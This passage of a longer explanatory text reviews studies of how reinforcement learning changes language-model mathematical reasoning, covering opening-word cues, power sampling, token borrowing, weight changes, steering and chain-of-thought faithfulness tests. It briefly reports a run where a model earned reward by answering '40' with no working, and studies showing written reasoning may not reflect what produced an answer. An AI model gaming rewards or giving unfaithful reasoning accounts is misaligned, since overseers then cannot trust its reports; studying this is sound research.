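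To see where training had changed the models, Wang and colleagues gave each base model and its trained version the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. The difference was greatest at the first two positions and small afterwards. Training raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo and of the "Alright" opening from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B.

In another test, one model wrote the opening of each answer, through the first blank line and the two tokens after it, and the other model wrote the rest. The base model scored 77.7% on MATH-500 when it continued the trained model's openings. The trained model scored 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, two points above the 41.7% the base model scored on its own. So on these problems, nearly all the benefit of training came from how the answer began.

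That benefit could also depend on the prompt. A trained version of the larger Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% with the prompt used in training but 54.3% with a different one. With the cue, it scored 92.4% on the second prompt, about the same as the untrained base model with a cue (91.5%).

Not every model has such a cue. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried helped Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the earlier finding that a smaller Llama needed examples of good reasoning habits before reinforcement learning improved it much.

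### Chicken as a cue

The word "Okay" contains no advice about mathematics, so its effect must come from what the model learned to generate after it. Ai2 trained Olmo-3-7B on a very large body of general text, then on a smaller, more selective mixture in a stage called mid-training. The mixture includes synthetic reasoning traces, which are long solutions written by other language models, and 83% of these traces begin with "Okay".

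Wang and colleagues tested the connection by going back to the model as it stood before mid-training and training it again on edited text. They made three versions, each from the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. One version used the original text, and another had "chicken" wherever the original had "okay". The last also had "Okay," in place of the label "Question:" in a set of short question-and-answer documents. The scores are for MATH-500:

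| Opening | Original text (%) | "Okay" becomes "chicken" (%) | Also "Question:" becomes "Okay," (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

Given "Chicken" as an opening to an algebra problem, the model trained on the original text invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the renamed text wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem, though it still treated a roast chicken as food.

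"Okay" still worked after the renaming because it had already helped before mid-training. But the model almost stopped producing it, and its probability after a blank line fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. "Okay" lost its effect only in the version that placed it before questions, where the model responded by writing a new question.

The scores are low because these runs used 10 billion tokens, a tenth of Ai2's usual mid-training. On the full 100 billion, renaming raised the score with "Chicken" from 18.2% to 76.9%. The same edit worked on another model, SmolLM3-3B, though reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of its training text in that run. The edits also raised Olmo's score with no opening supplied. This remains unexplained, but the increase is far too small to account for the change with "Chicken".

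Wang and colleagues then did the same to an instruction. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10 billion tokens, trained the model, and tested it with each phrase in the prompt. The edit raised the score with "Think duck duck goose" from 6.4% to 16.5%, and with "Think step by step" from 12.2% to 14.9%. So a phrase can trigger written reasoning even if its everyday meaning has nothing to do with reasoning. Meaning may still matter to step-by-step prompting, because the edited text used "duck duck goose" exactly where people write "step by step", and a model that learns words from their surroundings would learn to use the new phrase in the old sense.

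### Making likely answers likelier

An opening is one thing that training might change. Another idea is that reinforcement learning merely sharpens a base model, making answers that were already likely even likelier. If so, a program could get the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed such a program, which they call power sampling. It aims to produce each text with probability

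P_α(text) = P(text)^α / Σ P(text′)^α

where P is the base model's probability, the sum runs over all possible texts, and α is 4.

Power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling, a common practice that sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Beginning A leads to one text with probability 0.4, and beginning B leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling starts with A 40% of the time. Sharpening only the first choice with an exponent of 4 weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so A is chosen only 16% of the time. Power sampling applies the exponent to the probability of each whole text, which weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 3 × 0.2⁴, so it starts with A 84% of the time.

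No program can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the result by revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and keeps the new version with probability

min( 1, [P(new)^α · Q(old | new)] / [P(old)^α · Q(new | old)] )

where Q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new text from the old one. It makes ten such revisions before adding the next block, which takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

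On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the model reached after GRPO. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, so much of this gain did not need power sampling's revisions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried power sampling on harder problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised the score from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%, while always taking the most likely token scored 11.1%. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.8%, which beat ordinary sampling (9.6%) but hardly differed from always taking the most likely token (13.3%).

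Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Methods that favour probable text run this risk because a passage that has repeated several times will probably repeat again. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes a later method that concentrates the revisions where the base model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested their own variant with a similar aim, and it scored 9.8% on the 120 problems.

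These results count against the idea that training only sharpens the base model's distribution, but they do not show that the base model lacked the right solutions. GRPO rewards correct answers, so it can make an unlikely correct solution more likely than a common mistake, whereas power sampling can only strengthen whichever of the two was already more likely.

### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues next replaced some of the base model's tokens with tokens from its trained version. At each step, both models received the prompt and the text generated so far. If their most likely next tokens matched, the program sampled a token from the base model as usual; otherwise, it used the trained model's most likely token.

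The program took about 4% of the tokens from the trained model, or some 250 in a typical answer. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, which swapped tokens in both directions wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set amount. Zhang and colleagues say its findings were similar.

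The table shows what each change did on the 120 AIME problems:

| Method | 1 attempt (%) | 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, with the base model's own likeliest token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model, with the trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

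Every answer with borrowed tokens began with "Alright". Supplying that word alone recovered 35% of the gain, and the later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Most of those points depended on using the trained model's tokens, since the base model's own most likely tokens at the same places added only 1.5.

Few of the borrowed tokens look like reasoning. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and found that three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording. But some led to a check. In one answer, after 404 and 405 were added to get 809, "Wait" replaced the token the base model would have chosen, and a check for double-counting followed.

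Such words seem to help only when there is something to check, and simple rules for inserting them lowered performance. One rule forced "Wait" where the base model was about to write a section heading after a formula, and the score fell to 4.5%. Under another rule, all 282 answers with six or more forced "Wait"s were wrong, although the trained model uses the word nearly six times per answer.

Borrowing also avoided a drawback of training seen in the pass@k experiments. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model 61.6%, so training no longer gave an advantage. With borrowed tokens, the base model solved 67.5%. The 95% interval for its lead over the trained model was 0.8 to 11.0 points, but the interval for its lead over the base model alone included zero. Taking 92% of whole answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model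 solved only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the models within an answer. The comparison does not account for the extra compute that borrowing needs to run two models for every token.

The trained model's narrower range of solutions at 256 attempts is therefore not an inevitable result of its better choices, and pass@k for the trained model alone can understate the usefulness of what it learned.

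### Why the opening did less on AIME

Both studies found that the first word matters, but Wang and colleagues recovered nearly all of the gain with it in several cases, while Zhang and colleagues recovered only a third. Harder problems explain part of the difference. The same cue recovered the whole gain for the same Olmo models on MATH-500 but about half on AIME 2024. A long competition problem gives a model many chances to go wrong after a good start.

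Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B with its cue did slightly better on AIME 2024 than its trained version. That version had relatively little training: Wang and colleagues trained it for 300 steps on MATH problems, with 512 attempts per step and at most 4,096 tokens per attempt. Zhang and colleagues trained on a different set of mathematics problems for 460 steps, with 1,024 attempts per step. This was about three times as many attempts in total. More training may have improved more of the later choices, and an opening cannot reproduce those improvements.

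The two studies also chose their openings differently. Zhang and colleagues used the trained model's most common first word. Wang and colleagues searched for an opening for the same base model, Qwen3-4B, using a somewhat different prompt, and found "To determine". In the borrowing experiment, "Alright" replaced "To" in about half of the answers. An opening that suited the base model better might have recovered more than 35%. A longer limit might have as well, since Zhang and colleagues stopped answers at 8,192 tokens and Wang and colleagues at 31,744.

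Wang and colleagues found that the two models barely differ after the opening, but they averaged the difference at each position over many answers, so their finding is compatible with hundreds of later changes. If the models disagree sharply at one position in 25, and at different places in each answer, the average at any one position looks small. A 6,000-token answer would still contain 240 disagreements.

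### Where the borrowed choices came from

The borrowing experiment does not show that the base model could have reasoned this well by itself, because the borrowed tokens came from a trained model. Even if each of the 250 choices were only between two equally likely tokens, together they could carry 250 bits of information, far more than the roughly ten needed to specify an AIME answer.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* reports that a base model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 13.0% on six mathematics tests, while the reasoning version of the same model averaged 43.4%. When about 13% of the base model's tokens came from a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, its average rose to 52.4%, a gain about 130% as large as the one from its own reasoning training. Some of the larger model's ability must have come with the tokens, so the percentage recovered this way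 can't measure how much ability the base model already had.

Which tokens the small model borrowed also mattered. Borrowing 4% of tokens at the points of greatest disagreement gave 29.1%, more than the 26.4% from borrowing 25% at random.

Zhang and colleagues built a classifier to find those points using only the base model's probabilities and the position in the text. Given one position where the trained model's predictions differed strongly from the base model's and another where they did not, it ranked the two correctly about 97% of the time. The base model is uncertain at those points, but neither its own most likely token nor a fixed rule worked nearly as well there as the trained model's choice, so training mostly improved which token was chosen where the base model was already uncertain.

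The objection has much less force against the two-token cues. Wang and colleagues found them using only the base model, and each cue is the same for every problem, as "Let's think step by step" is, so it can't contain the solutions. Olmo's weights could evidently solve most of MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, given the right start. But the base model produced that start on its own only about one time in seven.

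### How the reasoning got into the base model

Saying that an ability was "already there" doesn't explain how the model acquired it. Olmo's mid-training mixture includes reasoning traces from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ and Google's Gemini. Olmo learned from them by ordinary next-token prediction, much as a Qwen model had learned from R1's solutions in DeepSeek's distillation. So part of what reinforcement learning brought out in Olmo may have come from reinforcement learning on other companies' models.

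The style of the answers supports this. After "Okay", 97% of Olmo's answers contained a checking phrase, such as "let me double-check", and 77% were correct. After "To", which leads to textbook-like explanations, 5% contained such a phrase and 57% were correct. The advantage of "Okay" over no cue also grew during mid-training, when the model was trained on the traces.

But the cue already helped at the end of pretraining, before that stage. The models that solved school arithmetic with written steps in 2022 also predated reasoning models, so they must have learned to write steps from other text. The traces probably taught models to work at greater length and more carefully, building on an ability they already partly had.

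Wang and colleagues warn that the effects may be especially strong in Olmo and SmolLM3, whose training text repeatedly pairs similar openings with reasoning. They did not retrain Qwen3, so their experiments don't show where its response to "Alright" came from. Even for Olmo, nobody has yet compared the results of applying reinforcement learning to the model before and after mid-training, which would show how much of the final score depends on the traces.

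The two-token results support the view that only observers' judgement changed. The evidence is good for the last stage of training, at least for Olmo on MATH-500, but weaker for the whole period since 2022. A base model from 2025 may have been trained on thousands of long solutions by reasoning models, which a base model from 2022 could not have been. Both had the same next-token objective, but the different text produced different weights.

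## What reasoning training changes inside the network

The token experiments changed a base model's text but not its weights. Other researchers have compared weights before and after reinforcement learning, and studied activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer while a model writes. Many found small changes and concluded that training mostly brings out what the base model could already do. But a small change can have a large effect, and some of these changes are larger than they appear.

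### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after training, counting a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, with 86.0% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Next-token training on example answers usually left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

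Even so, DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion weights, so 14% is about 94 billion. The changes also reached almost every weight matrix in every layer. A later paper, *Sparsity Curse* (2026), found more changes in the middle layers after both kinds of training.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated one training run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original run, so the other weights had not needed to change.

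Next-token prediction, like reinforcement learning, can change few weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the model's own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. A model already gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so learning from them takes little adjustment. The source of the training text seems to matter more here than the objective.

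Rounding accounts for part of the result. Most models store each weight in a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008. Training programs often keep a more precise copy of the weight, in which smaller changes add up. If each training step moves the weight by 0.000001, a typical amount, the 16-bit value changes only after about 80 steps in the same direction.

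The fixed cutoff of 0.00001 misses smaller changes. A weight that grows from 0.000010 to 0.000019 has nearly doubled but still counts as unchanged. For one of the ten models, a much stricter cutoff lowered the share of weights counted as unchanged from 80.8% to 52.5%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured newer models with a test suited to the 16-bit format and found that 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, so that each step was large enough not to be lost to rounding, most of the apparent stability disappeared. In five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, the changes tended to affect the same weights, which rounding does not explain. For one matrix, 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude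 that the pretrained network largely determines where reinforcement learning changes it.

The number of weights changed by training is a poor guide to new abilities. Training changed about 64% of the weights in the second version of ProRL, more than in any other reinforcement-learning model that Zhu and colleagues measured. Yet in the many-attempts comparison, there were more questions it could no longer solve than questions it could newly solve.

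### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, limited how many numbers training could adjust. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and adds a correction:

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and the P's are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training changes only the v's, which many weight matrices can share. Changing one v shifts many weights in a fixed pattern.

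Training only 13 numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to predict the next token of worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and next-token training reached 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that next-token training has to fit every detail of a solution, relevant or not, while a reward singles out what affects the answer.

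They also trained on harder problems and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, training 13 numbers recovered about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, training 196 numbers recovered only 29% of the gain, and training 392 recovered 70%. On AIME 2024, the base model's score rose from 13.3% to 26.7% after training 392 numbers and to 40.0% after training all the weights.

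The GSM8K result also depends on the test conditions. In the experiment on harder problems, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, and training 13 numbers raised that only to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore have only made up for an unsuitable prompt or strict marking.

Still, 26 bytes is only 208 bits, far too little to hold the answers to GSM8K's problems or a detailed account of how to solve them. Nearly everything the model needed must therefore have been in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already there and only the style had to change, for example towards longer answers. This fits the finding that the two-token cues had a similar effect on some models.

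Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The smallest update that works depends on what the network learned before.

### Steering a base model

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a network's activations at one layer while it generates text. This makes some kinds of text more likely without changing the weights. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used steering to test whether base models could already carry out the steps that reasoning models take.

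They began by sorting each reasoning model's sentences into kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few entries in a fixed list of directions:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector and the d's are the directions, called features. Most of the z's are zero for any given x. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages where its z is largest. Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 5 to 15 features per model, so that each would stand for a broad kind of step.

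They then trained one steering vector for each kind of step, to push the base model towards the token that the reasoning model preferred. The combined system runs both models on the text so far. If they predict the same next token, the system uses it. Otherwise, the system identifies the kind of step from the reasoning model's activations and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model then produces the token.

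The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models in the table are Qwen2.5 base models trained directly with reinforcement learning. R1-Distill was trained by next-token prediction on R1's solutions, and QwQ was trained first on worked reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The scores are for MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Base model (%) | Steered base model (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
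|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four ORZ models and 11% for four distilled ones. It affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in the ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. The pass@k experiments are consistent with this, since distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve.

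In two ORZ models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500, but picking the kind of step at random recovered only 20% to 28%. Steering with random directions made the base models perform worse than no steering.

However, the steering vectors were themselves trained. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, each vector contains 1,536 numbers, so a set of 5 to 15 vectors contains about 7,700 to 23,000. Morris and colleagues obtained large gains with far fewer trained numbers, so training the vectors may have added abilities to the base model as well as exposing ones it already had. Vectors of the same kind did little for distilled models, which is evidence against this, but Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may work less well for those models.

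The share of the gap recovered, 76% on average, also varied between tests. ORZ-32B's base model recovered 94% on GSM8K, but the 7- and 32-billion-weight models recovered only 49% to 60% on the two sets of harder problems. The rest of the gap could be due to new steps, better versions of old ones, or changes that a few fixed vectors cannot reproduce. The reasoning model also had to run throughout to decide the timing, so the experiment doesn't show how hard those decisions are to learn.

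### Two searches for new features

Two studies from 2026 used much larger sparse autoencoders to follow individual features during reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September) found mostly changes in format. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May) found 13 features that it describes as new reasoning behaviours.

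| | September study | May study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| Training followed | Steps 0 to 600 | Steps 2 to 58 |
| Layer examined | 27 of 28 | 16 |
| Features in the autoencoder | 12,288 | 24,576 |
| Models the autoencoder learned from | The starting model and all later checkpoints | The final checkpoint only |
| Quantity followed | Each feature's average strength | How strongly a feature favours reasoning words |

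In the September study, about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas, while those that weakened responded more to the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

The reward helps explain this. An answer earned it only if the result was correct and stood inside a particular marker. The researchers therefore counted correct answers both with the marker and in any format. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations:

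| Model | Correct and marked (%) | Correct in any format (%) | Marker present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Most of the apparent improvement in mathematics was a habit of marking the answer, which steering reproduced. According to the abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain, though in these figures the steered model did slightly better than the trained one. When the steering was twice as strong, the model produced almost no correct answers.

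Longer training changed the result. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, and nearly every answer had the marker. The paper's table gives 30.0% as the starting model's score, so some of the rise may have come from the earlier steps. The percentages fit a test of 120 problems, where correct answers would have risen from 36 to 49. The improvement is probably real, but chance could account for part of it.

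The study checked 29 GSM8K problems, all of which a base model solved within 64 attempts. This check does not explain the gain, because it used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That model already solved the problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average before reinforcement learning, so they were never far beyond that model's ability.

The study also found that worked examples in the prompt nearly matched the effect of reinforcement learning on the easier benchmark, GSM8K, but not on the harder one, MATH-500. Before reinforcement learning, adding examples raised the model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after reinforcement learning with no examples in the prompt. On MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

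The 13 features in the May study scored near zero in the earliest checkpoints and clearly above zero by step 58. One responds to the openings of structured solutions, another to "we can write" before a new equation, and another to verbs such as "test". The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning built these behaviours from scratch.

The measurements do not establish that reasoning training created new features. The score is roughly a feature's share of all activity on a list of reasoning words, minus its share on other words. A feature that accounts for 0.02% of the activity on both sets of words is active but scores about zero. A rising score may therefore mean that an old feature became more selective. The plot also starts at step 2 and omits the base model, and the autoencoder was trained only on the final checkpoint.

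One of the 13 features responds to the sentence that announces the final answer, which is a matter of format, as in the September study. The other 12 correspond to things the base model must often have done already, because it solved 65% of MATH-500 before training and could hardly have done so without writing equations or trying out steps.

### What a small change can do

A small change to a network can still have a large effect on its answers, because a model uses its weights again for every token. In the five-cups puzzle, raising the chance that each line is correct by less than a thousandth was enough for a model that usually failed on 1,000 swaps to usually succeed.

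Training on a single problem can have a large effect. In one run of the May study, the only problem was a geometry question on which the model sometimes earned the reward by answering "40" without showing any working. After 58 training steps, average answer length had fallen from 511 tokens to 46, and MATH-500 accuracy had dropped from 65.0% to 48.4%. Training on a different single problem raised MATH-500 accuracy from 64.0% to 71.4%, about the same level as training on the full set achieved.

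The size of an update limits how much information training can have added, at least when that size is measured in bits. TinyLoRA's 26 bytes cannot contain a large new body of mathematical knowledge, though they might be enough to combine existing skills in a new way. The billions of weights changed in R1-Zero set no such limit. Update size is therefore much stronger evidence that the ability was already present for Qwen on GSM8K than for R1-Zero's improvement on AIME.

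Failing to find a new feature is weak evidence that there is none. The September study's autoencoder leaves about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The study's main measurements come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so they could easily miss a feature that matters only halfway through a long solution. The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. Venhoff and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that when researchers retrain a large autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, only about 30% of the features match. The September study describes an artificial test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but reports no results from it.

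Nor does a new feature prove a new ability. The May study also trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems and counted the features that emerged in only one of them:

| Training problems | Features that emerged only here | Average on five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 30.9 |
| Easy | 5 | 33.6 |
| Medium | 4 | 38.1 |
| Hard | 35 | 31.9 |

Hard problems led to by far the most new features but almost no improvement. The researchers think many of the 35 features are probably statistical artefacts.

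An ability can also depend on how long features stay active. The September study identified a set of features linked to arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of format features changed it by less than one point. But holding the arithmetic features at a fixed strength in the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added in that comparison. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answers but faded during the untrained model's.

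This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding about timing. The evidence suggests that, in models with up to 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics mostly changes when a model uses steps it already has and how long it continues them. A search for new features could miss such a change, even if the change let the model solve problems that the base model almost never solves. None of these studies examined activations on problems that the base model had failed in hundreds of attempts, where a new ability would be easiest to recognise.

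## Whether the visible text is the reasoning

A reasoning model writes pages of working, with phrases like "wait" and "let me check", and this is often the first difference from older chatbots that people notice. But the network may reach its answer in a different way from the one the text describes. If so, longer or more careful-looking text is weak evidence that the model itself has changed.

People often run three questions together:

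- Does the text affect the answer?
- If it does, is that because of what the text means, or would other text work as well?
- Does the text report what really caused the answer?

Suppose a model works through the kiwi problem and writes "102 + 88 = 190". If a tester changes the line to "102 + 98 =" and the model then answers 200, the text affects the answer through its meaning. The text may still be an incomplete report of what led to the answer. For example, if the prompt mentions that a teacher got 190, that remark may have made the model more likely to write the whole calculation, but it would not appear in the calculation.

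### Cutting and corrupting the text

Researchers at Anthropic ran some of the best-known tests before reasoning models existed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a chat model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, usually three to six sentences long. The researchers cut each chain off after each sentence, asked the model for an answer, and checked whether it matched the answer after the full chain. In a separate test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the chat model continued from there.

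The last two columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Correct without steps (%) | Correct with steps (%) | Changed by cutting (%) | Changed by a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA, logic problems | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
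| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 71 | 66 | 12 | 23 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

The model relied heavily on the steps for algebra, but they made almost no difference on school science questions, which it could answer without them. The gain in accuracy is a poor measure of this reliance. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but hardly raised the score.

One of the algebra problems says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. After a mistake inserted into the model's working changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It followed the wrong figure even though the question still contained the correct one.

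Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the chains without changing their meaning, and accuracy stayed about the same. Changing the meaning of one sentence, by contrast, often changed the answer. For problems like those in AQuA, this is fairly good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the text affects the answer.

The test with mistakes can understate how much a model uses its text, because the model may correct the mistake as it continues. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their text for most tasks, and that models relied on it less for easier addition problems. This is likely because a more capable model can solve more of these problems in a single run of the network.

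### Steps that make little difference

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a long chain affects the answer. They stop the model right after a step, make it answer at once, and record how probable its original final answer is. Then they repeat this with slightly different numbers in the step, in the earlier steps, or in both. The score for a step s is

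TTS(s) = ½ · ( |P(s, C) − P(s′, C)| + |P(s, C′) − P(s′, C′)| )

where P is the probability of the original answer, C is the text before the step, and s′ and C′ are the versions with altered numbers. Suppose altering a step lowers P from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when it is not. The score is then ½ · (0.02 + 0.30), or 0.16. The second difference picks up steps that look redundant only because the same result also stands elsewhere in the text.

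Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On problems from MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers put wrong numbers into the earlier text and left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer. Counting words like "wait", as DeepSeek did after the "aha moment", therefore cannot show how often a model uses its checks.

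The test measures a step's effect only on an immediate answer, so it can miss the step's influence on later reasoning. Setting up the right equation early in a long solution may do little for an immediate answer, because the model has not yet solved the equation, but everything that follows may depend on it. Later steps scored higher on average, as one would expect if the test misses this kind of influence.

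Zhao and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains and gave the rest back to the model. The model kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead. However, a finished chain contains results that the removed steps helped produce. If someone deletes "2 × 44 = 88" and "44 + 58 = 102" from the kiwi solution and leaves "102 + 88 = 190", any model can still read off the answer, even though the model that wrote the solution needed the deleted lines to write the remaining one.

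A training experiment avoids this problem. After training on 300 of these shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B wrote its own solutions to new problems. It scored 88% on MATH, the same as before, with an average of 488 tokens instead of 732. (The abstract reports a 66% reduction, but 66% is the share of tokens that remained.) So about a third of the text was dispensable on problems of this difficulty, at least after a little more training.

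Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models relied less on their text. The difference may be due to the tasks. A large model can answer a school science question without writing out steps, but many MATH problems are too long for that. The theory of written steps also predicts that longer problems require them.

### Apple's puzzles

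If writing more text lets a model do a longer computation, the model should be able to follow a simple procedure for as long as it has room to write. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with puzzles they could make larger without changing the rules.

The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacked blocks.

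Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek's R1 with the ordinary chat model V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better, even when both had the same token budget. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. The results on medium puzzles suggest that the long text helped, though R1 and V3 also differ in their weights.

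Two further results made the paper famous. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less, although it had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt contained the full procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues had expected following a given procedure to be much easier than finding one.

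### Output limits and impossible crossings

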